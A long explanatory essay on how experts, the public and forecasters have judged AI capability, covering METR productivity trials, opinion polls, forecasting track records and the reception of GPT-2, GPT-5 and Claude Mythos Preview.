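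A newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), had 54 computer science students build a website with either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that left them to write the code themselves. The agent helped students complete the task at first, but they understood the resulting code much less well. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less. Students then had to extend their code without the agent, and a lack of understanding could slow them down at that stage. People who judge an agent by how quickly they get a first version will not count any time lost later.

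That experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it can't show how much time an agent saves over working without AI. METR wrote in May 2026 that it knew of only one study, its own first trial, that had measured both perceived and actual gains on the same work. No later trial seems to have done this with current agents. The best evidence that people misjudge their own speedup therefore comes from a trial of tools that are now well out of date, and the people who rely most on agents are the least willing to take part in a new one.

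### How 19% became a slogan

In a note on how it presented the trial, METR says it considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate the speedup from AI, which it thought was statistically stronger than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere. It feared that people would take a headline about a slowdown to mean that AI tools were useless. But METR had measured a slowdown, and playing it down because it did not fit the staff's own view of AI would also have been a distortion. It chose to say that AI had slowed these developers down, and put details about who they were and what they worked on in the main chart's title and subtitle, since many people would see only the chart.

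Coverage of the trial still left out many of the details. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI was making workplaces more efficient, which is a broad claim to base on 16 programmers. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) still listed the 19% slowdown first among its key points on 4 March 2026, eight days after METR had announced the problems with its second trial. In July 2026, a headline on the Chinese portal Sina said that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%. By then the models in the trial were more than a year old. The headline's figure was also wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer gets 16% less done per hour.

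Researchers have also left out details when citing the result. Sergeyuk et al. say it shows that AI assistants increase the time tasks take by 19%, without saying whose tasks. He et al. specify experienced open-source developers, but they call the trial the largest field study of such developers, although METR's second study had more than three times as many participants.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts in which enthusiasts claimed that METR's second trial had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from the ten returning developers, and its interval included zero. METR had published it to explain why nobody should rely on it. The posts also left out the 4% figure for the 47 new developers.

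Both slogans include a percentage but omit the part of the research that applies to the person repeating it. A sceptic who quotes the 19% to dismiss a colleague's claim about a current agent is right that the colleague's impression is poor evidence. That justifies asking for a measurement, such as timing comparable tasks with and without AI, but not assuming that the colleague is slower. Corrections also spread less well than the original news. The blogger at Birchtree remembers news of the first study being "all over the place", but came across METR's February update only months later.

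## What experts and the public expect, and how their forecasts have scored

Polls reach many more people than trials do, but most cover how people feel about AI, and few cover what people think it can do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. The largest group, at 99 studies, dealt with general perceptions of AI or trust in it, and almost none of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence. Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid technical questions. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she keeps jargon out of survey questions because many respondents would struggle with it.

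How people feel about AI is a poor guide to how capable they think it is, because people can dislike AI for being too capable. In a 2025 Pew study, 64% of the American public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. People who expect this presumably think AI will be able to do much of the work, so the gloomier group may have the higher opinion of AI's ability. For truck-driving jobs the order was reversed, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer.

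Respondents also mean different things by "AI". In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans evenly split over whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks (42% to 41%), while a Pew poll found 50% concerned and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* attributes such contradictions partly to these different meanings. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology they first think of when they hear "AI", 29% named chatbots, about one in ten named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents.

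### Experts and the public

Two studies asked similar questions of people who work on AI and people who do not. The larger is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), and the other is *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026).

| | McClain and colleagues | Loakman and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,013 authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, living in the US | 76 academics and industry practitioners, mostly in Europe |
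| Public | 5,410 US adults from a panel recruited at random | 212 volunteers, mostly in Europe |
| Date of answers | August to October 2024 | 2025 |
| Subject of the question | AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years | AI's long-term impact on society, such as over the next 10 years |
| Experts with a favourable view | 56% | 33% |
| Public with a favourable view | 17% | 10% |

Experts were more favourable in both studies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Pew's sample of the public is representative of American adults, but its expert sample represents only the experts who replied. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers. Their 33% amounts to 25 practitioners. Their question was also ambiguous, because they asked how people "perceive the impact of AI on society to change long-term".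 Someone who thinks AI does great harm now and will do slightly less in ten years could reasonably give either a good or a bad rating.

Part of the gap between experts and the public comes from the high share of men among the experts. In Pew's expert sample, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact. Given the overall expert figure, this implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, and the gap would shrink from 39 points to 33.

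People who work on AI do not always view it favourably. In the study by Loakman and Lin, more practitioners expected a negative long-term impact (51%) than a positive one. About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between them and the rest of the public. If technical familiarity made experts favourable, these respondents' views should have fallen between those of experts and the rest of the public.

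### Whether access explains the gap

No major poll has recorded both which model people use and what they think it can do, so the polls can't be used to test Karpathy's view that old and free models explain much of the scepticism.

Few people have used the tools that impressed Karpathy. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had at some time used a system that completes tasks autonomously, which is between 4% and 5% of all adults if nobody else had used one. Only 4% paid for ChatGPT themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. For Claude, each figure was 1%. Microsoft Copilot had more subscribers, but they included people who get it as part of Microsoft 365, and over half of the subscribers were not sure how they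 were paying for it.

The figures were similar a year earlier. When Imagining the Digital Future (2025) surveyed 500 users of language models, 80% used only free versions, 16% had a subscription that someone else paid for and 4% paid for their own.

Even if agents turned all their users into enthusiasts, the national average would move by less than five points. Most people could still be unimpressed because they use free models, but a national poll can hardly show this, because it reaches too few people with better tools for a comparison. The 9% in the Ipsos survey is about 93 people, and Ipsos did not report results for groups smaller than 100.

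Many users could not say which model they were judging. A quarter of users said they were not sure how often a service had switched them to a slower or less capable version. A survey on access and beliefs would therefore need to check account records as well as question people.

Pew's question about how helpful chatbots are comes closest to testing Karpathy's account. In *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 61% of experts who had used a chatbot called it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Experts probably had better models, so the result fits his account. But it fits equally well with experts having written better prompts, used chatbots for programming, or liked them more to begin with. The answers also date from 2024, before most people could use an agent.

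People who pay for AI also tend to use it differently, which makes these explanations harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that paid subscribers use AI for work much more than free users do. If subscribers turned out to be more impressed, the cause could be the model they use or the work they do with it. METR's survey of technical workers reached many people with the newest tools, but it had no comparison group and asked about speed and value instead of capability.

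Using AI more does not seem to make people approve of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but are more likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. About half of adults never use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users found them helpful. Young people's answers suggest that some people find chatbots useful and still expect AI to do harm, so a low opinion of AI's social impact is not evidence that someone has only tried a bad model.

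The difference between free and paid models hardly matters to people who never use chatbots. Six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Only 5% thought it highly likely that they would use one within a year. Any opinions they hold about AI's capability come from news, other people and screenshots.

### Experts who disagree with one another

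In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). The institute regularly asks the panel's 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry workers to estimate the probability of future events. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Comparing the groups helps test whether people with better information agree more.

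For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science between August and September 2025, including how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The experts were all estimating the same fairly well-defined event, so different feelings about AI's social impact cannot explain the spread.

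The two groups would also have drawn different conclusions about the near future. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, and *P* were the probability over a period *T*, the probability of a solution by an earlier time *t* would be

1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*)

September 2025 to the end of 2040 is about 15.3 years. If the chance of a solution stayed constant over that period, an expert who gave an 81% chance of one by the end of 2040 should have given about 12% for one by November 2026, and an expert who gave 30% should have given about 3%. That month mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The outcome favours the first expert by more than four to one, but a solution so soon was unlikely under either forecast. Both experts probably expected AI to keep improving, which would make their figures for 2026 lower still.

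A small change in a question's wording can determine whether its forecasts can be scored yet. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, covers the same seven problems but requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In August 2025 its 18 forecasters gave a median date of August 2035. A proof produced with AI's help can settle LEAP's question but not this one.

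LEAP's most widely quoted result is easy to misread. The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid. After a critic pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

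Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts about general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Businesses take time to adopt technology, which would explain some delay, but hardly one this long. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

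Wording explains only part of the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### How people end up in different camps

People may choose their jobs partly because of their existing views of AI. Someone who expects it to transform the world has a reason to join a company that builds it, while someone who thinks the claims are inflated has a reason to study its failures. Their work then affects what evidence they see. Company staff see new models before anyone else and spend their days making them work. Critics collect mistakes, and some build tests from questions that models get wrong, as Wu and colleagues did with variations on the car wash question. Both groups can be honest and still overestimate how typical their evidence is.

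Pew's experts did differ by employer. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Academics were also more likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (61% compared with 50%). These differences could arise because people choose jobs that fit their opinions, or because they come to trust the industry that pays them. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by surveying doctoral students before they take their first job and again a few years later.

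An expert's employer appears to be a poor guide to their forecasts, though it seems to matter more for their trust in companies. In LEAP, computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers made similar forecasts on average, although individuals within each group disagreed. If optimists about capability had mostly gone into industry, the 57 industry respondents should have forecast faster progress than the others. However, these respondents had agreed to join a forecasting panel, so they may be less committed to a camp than their colleagues.

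Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who expect AI to harm society may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction, though they did not ask respondents about their motives.

The heads of AI companies have tended to give earlier dates than the panel, and they have investors, customers and recruits to impress. The Economist, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, wrote that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". This motive is a reason to discount their claims, as with the hyping developer described earlier, but the claims can still be checked against what happened.

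### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast long-term catastrophes and nearer events, and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Domain experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard.

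The olympiad was part of a pattern. In its first accuracy results, published in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both groups had also underestimated how well models would score on several standard benchmarks, and that the superforecasters had underestimated by more. One surprise alone would not prove a forecaster wrong, because events with a 2% probability should happen about one time in fifty.

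Progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was also faster than expected. When Epoch published the first problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch added a still harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but no plausible revision would explain most of the rise. Tao's estimate proved wrong in less than two years, on harder problems than the ones he had seen.

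Benchmarks like this one tend to make people underestimate future progress. Their designers look for problems that current models cannot solve, so scores start low. A score of 5% shows that the problems are hard for today's models, but not how long they will stay hard. Someone who takes it to mean that 95% of the work remains will expect slow progress.

Some critics have confidently predicted that language models would never learn certain things. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. He argued that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would not learn it from text. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object. LeCun's broader view, that text alone is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be right,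 but his example did not support it.

Surveys of experts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task came 13 years sooner than in a survey one year before. By the standard of the newer survey, the earlier forecast was too late. Dorst's argument gives some reason to doubt the newer date, 2047, as well, because anyone who expects the next survey to bring the date forward again should already have moved it.

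### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known recent overestimate is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

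The first part of Amodei's forecast had a number, 90%, and a deadline, September 2025. He did not specify whose code he meant, but the natural reading is code in general. On that reading the forecast failed, since even Google, which had strong reason to use AI heavily, reported in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code. Amodei replied that month that 90% was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That may be true, but a forecast about one company's code is much easier to get right than one about everyone's. The second part of the forecast is almost impossible to mark wrong because Amodei used the word "may".

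By December 2025, three months after Amodei's deadline, Karpathy had stopped correcting AI's code. For him and many other programmers, the forecast was off by only months, which people who quote it as proof of hype often leave out. Someone who had dismissed it as marketing in September would have been right about the date but badly prepared for how programming changed that winter.

An older forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, missed by more. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were short of radiologists. Like Amodei, Hinton has since defended a narrower claim than the one most listeners heard, saying that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, which is one part of a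 radiologist's job.

People often seem to underestimate AI when they predict whether a model can pass a defined test, and to overestimate it when they predict how soon it will take over a kind of work. This may be because training can raise a test score within months, but a hospital or a software company also has to check the output, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for errors. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from changes to society, and find that much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up the three. A person could therefore be right to think both that experts underestimate AI and that executives exaggerate it.

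The pattern has exceptions. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. His forecast overestimated capability. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was excellent at mathematics but failed the car wash question.

All of these cases are also famous because the forecasts missed. Journalists rarely write about an executive's unremarkable prediction that came true, so a list of failures can't show how often leaders or critics are right. Finding that out requires a record of all their predictions, collected before anyone knows the outcomes.

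### Whether a good record carries over

The persuasion tournament is a rare test of whether forecasters who did well before do well on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions. On the olympiad question they did worse than the domain experts, who had given the outcome almost four times the probability. One likely reason is that superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened and expect change to be slow, which is usually right for wars and elections but was wrong for mathematics benchmarks.

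However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been settled. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. So, at least on this evidence, people can't use accuracy on near-term questions to decide which side to believe about the distant future.

The record is too short to rank individual forecasters with any confidence, because chance can easily make the better one look worse. Suppose two forecasters each make ten predictions and give each a 70% chance. The first is well calibrated, meaning that 70% of such predictions come true in the long run, but there is still a 15% chance that five or fewer of these ten will. Only half of the second forecaster's predictions come true in the long run, but there is a 17% chance that seven or more of these ten will.

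That calculation treats the predictions as independent, and predictions about AI rarely are. The olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize all depended on how fast models improved at mathematics. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have been right about all three, and anyone who expected slow progress would have been wrong, so the three results are closer to one success or failure than to three. A person who predicts rapid progress whatever the evidence would have an excellent record on these questions, but would keep making the same prediction if progress stopped.

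Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, though more are coming. In June 2026, LEAP's eighth wave asked about near-term progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time people need for it. Those forecasts can be checked for accuracy once the results are in. LEAP also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but comparing the two sets of answers shows only who changed their mind.

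Critics and enthusiasts can add to the record of scored forecasts by agreeing on terms in advance. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code with little human help. Marcus loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

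## Three model releases and how they were received

Miles Brundage, who took the other side of Marcus's bet, co-wrote OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of the language model GPT-2 with six others. People still bring up that announcement when they think an AI company is exaggerating. GPT-5 in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also drew accusations of exaggeration, and enough time has passed to compare first judgements of all three models with later evidence. For each model, it helps to separate what the developer claimed, what outsiders could check in the week of the release, what they concluded, and what turned out to be true.

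### GPT-2, February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) claimed that the model wrote coherent paragraphs and had set records on many language benchmarks. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score over 92%. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

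OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It named misleading news articles, impersonation, fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Its post did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same thing, but it hoped to keep their number small at first, give researchers time to discuss the risks, and revisit the decision in six months. In a panel discussion reported by VentureBeat, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

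Many readers got a simplified account of OpenAI's concerns. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later contrasted those concerns with an "overwrought headline" about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI, whose email to journalists had mixed news about one model with an argument about text generators in general. OpenAI's representatives said they were mostly worried about text generators in general.

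That week, outsiders had only the small model, a technical paper and some samples that OpenAI had picked by hand but believed were fairly typical. They couldn't test how well the full model usually wrote, or whether it would be useful to a propagandist. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

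Other researchers were less polite. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that caution was justified because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media.

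OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the last one, it also gave results from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible each version's text was:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

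The last increase was so small that OpenAI took it as a reason to release the full model. Withholding it was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with over five times as many parameters.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The public didn't have the full model during those nine months, so this can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The years after November are more informative, and Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the original post, looked back on them in 2024.

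Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was flooding the internet with low-grade text to make money. Clark also thought that OpenAI should have run more experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had not tested its warning about impersonation. He suspected that holding the model back had led more people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong.

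People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm are therefore right about the model, but that memory is misleading about language models in general. Clark explains that he and his colleagues saw in GPT-2 the successors that anyone could build by making it larger, while their critics saw a text generator that wrote about fires burning under water. Both descriptions were accurate, and for about three years the critics' was more useful. But anyone who concluded in 2019 that language models were just a novelty badly misjudged what came next.

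### GPT-5, August 2025

By 2025 the successors had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations for GPT-5. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars* (9to5Mac, *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*). He told journalists that the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI promised a single system that would give "the best answer, every time". On the livestream, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student.

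Promises like these are hard to confirm because no test covers every topic, but one silly answer is enough to show that a model isn't an expert in all of them.

This time people could try the release themselves, but they were not all using the same model. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a set of models with a router, a program that chose which one answered each question. Goldman (2025) explained in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some of the models were cheap to run but weak, while the stronger ones were slower. Many users assumed they were dealing with one new model. The router also broke for part of the first day, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", Altman said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

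Repairing the router did not solve the problem. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting.

OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, so users could no longer compare GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's. Many of the complaints had little to do with capability. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. According to Fortune, Altman later admitted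 to reporters that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

The launch presentation gave people another reason for distrust. KnowTechie reported that one of its bar charts used a taller bar for a lower score. The mistake had no bearing on how well the model worked, but it made OpenAI's other figures look less carefully prepared.

In *GPT-5*, Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He listed its failures with the rules of chess and with labelling the parts of objects in pictures, but allowed that it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his own questions correctly. He judged it barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, and saw it as evidence of the wall he had predicted in 2022, with real progress in some respects and none in others. He also reported that on a betting site the chance of OpenAI having the best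 model at the end of August had dropped from 75% to 14% within an hour. The bet compared OpenAI with its rivals, so the chance could fall even if GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because companies expanded pretraining by training larger models on more text. When this began to bring smaller gains, he wrote, the companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a better one. He argued that post-training raised benchmark scores but did not produce large jumps in practical ability. He thought readers could safely ignore technology executives' predictions, "at least for now".

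### Whether progress had stalled

Measurements available at the time did not show a stall. Epoch AI compared the models on METR's time horizon, in this case the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25. Epoch found both jumps consistent with the long-term trend. The second jump also took less time. Dividing the months between releases by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the gain, gives a nearly constant pace:

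| | Gain in time horizon | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 33 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 29 | 6.2 |

William Falcon, who runs an AI company, told Goldman that every earlier step had been "a massive jump" but that GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. A likely reason for the mismatch is that OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in earlier models. One of these, o3, had come out in April 2025, less than four months before GPT-5. If time horizons double about every six months, someone moving from o3 to GPT-5 should have expected one about one and a half times as long, a change that is easy to miss in ordinary use. People who judged by the name would have expected the factor of 25. Marcus had assumed that OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable, and counted this as the prediction he got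 most wrong.

The time horizon is an incomplete answer to Newport, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and other technical work. Progress on them is compatible with his view that the gains had become narrower, and with Karpathy's later view that people who use AI for writing or advice would notice little. Epoch also described its choice of benchmarks as difficult and subjective, but other assessments from that month agreed with Epoch's. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found that the model matched its rivals on science questions, trailed Grok 4 on abstract puzzles, and improved in mathematics in line with the trend.

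A result in line with the trend contradicts both promises of a leap and claims of a stall, but it can still be a good reason to change one's mind. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher moved towards slower timelines because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible at the start of the year. That conclusion is much more modest than the idea that AI might not get much better for a while.

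Later data made the stall look even less plausible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the pace picked up in April 2024. If that is right, talk of a plateau came more than a year into a period of faster progress. Epoch links the acceleration to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These are forms of the post-training that Newport thought would bring only incremental gains.

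Marcus's narrower claim, that making models bigger would not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence, has held up better, and companies have since relied heavily on other methods. But by Christmas 2025, models were noticeably more useful than they had been in August, so "hit a wall" was wrong if it meant that their usefulness would stay roughly the same.

### Karpathy's change of view

Over the same months, Karpathy publicly expressed scepticism and then reported what changed. In his October 2025 interview, he agreed that coding models were especially weak at the work AI research requires. He said they were not very good at writing code unlike anything people had written before, and gave this as a reason for expecting general intelligence later than many of his colleagues did.

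On 26 January 2026 he described how he had worked since then. In November he had written about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December agents wrote 80%, and he made corrections and finishing touches. In a post that *Claude Code #4* quotes, he called this "easily the biggest change to my basic coding workflow" in about two decades of programming. He expected that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through something similar.

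These percentages describe how Karpathy worked, which he could observe. They don't measure how much more he got done, and METR's first trial gives reason not to guess that from the experience of using the tools. Because he kept trying new models, Karpathy was able to revise the part of his opinion that they had made outdated, but he didn't withdraw what he had said about general intelligence.

Other programmers put the turning point at about the same time. Willison has a blog category called "november-2025-inflection", and a year later he published an article whose title refers to three such turning points in twelve months. GPT-5's critics could not have known this in August. But Karpathy changed his habits less than four months after the launch, and anyone who had taken Newport's advice to look away would have missed the turning point. Newport had at least named programming as the field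 where the tools helped most, but the mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with his forecast.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said "demonstrates a leap" in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations rather than the public through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair important software first.

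As in 2019, most people could not check anything for themselves, but this time some outsiders could. Glasswing's members included large companies with their own security teams, and the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such abilities were already improving quickly. The institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and Quinn put that limit at the top of a report on the tests.

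People immediately compared the release to GPT-2. On 8 April, surprisetalk (2026) reposted a Slate article on the forum Hacker News under its 2019 headline, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. OpenAI had not said that, but seven years later people remembered the headline. One commenter wanted a compilation of such moments and was tired of companies overhyping their models, but also said they used OpenAI's Codex and loved it.

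In June, AbuAssar (2026) reopened the comparison on the same forum in *GPT-2*. One commenter thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generation would do, and called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine. Someone who would call any warning marketing can learn only from tests run by others. The same is true of the invented listener who expects a claim of a leap whatever the facts.

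In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped to me". The expert did not doubt some of the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions the flaws were found or how much people had helped. If the model were released to the public, the expert expected to see some advances, but far short of what Anthropic seemed to imply. Marcus himself added that AI does not have to be generally intelligent to cause harm.

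Those objections ask for particular pieces of evidence, which makes them more useful than the analogy with GPT-2. The analogy is not baseless, though. The seven authors of the 2019 post included Clark and Dario Amodei, both of whom went on to help found Anthropic, so it is fair to count that episode as part of their record. It is just very little evidence. Suppose someone has no idea how often such warnings are right. A standard rule for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next warning is right, after *s* correct ones out of *n*, as

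(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no track record, the estimated chance that a claimed leap is real is 50%. Counting GPT-2 as a plain false alarm lowers it to about 33%. An outside test whose result was only three times as likely if the leap was real as if it wasn't would then raise it to 60%.

OpenAI warned that people might misuse GPT-2, but it was unsure whether they would. Anthropic's warning was about specific flaws in existing programs, which the people who maintain those programs could confirm or deny.

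### What Epoch AI's review found

The fullest check of the public evidence came in June, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch distinguished discovering a weakness in a program from turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, and the dispute had tended to treat them as one.

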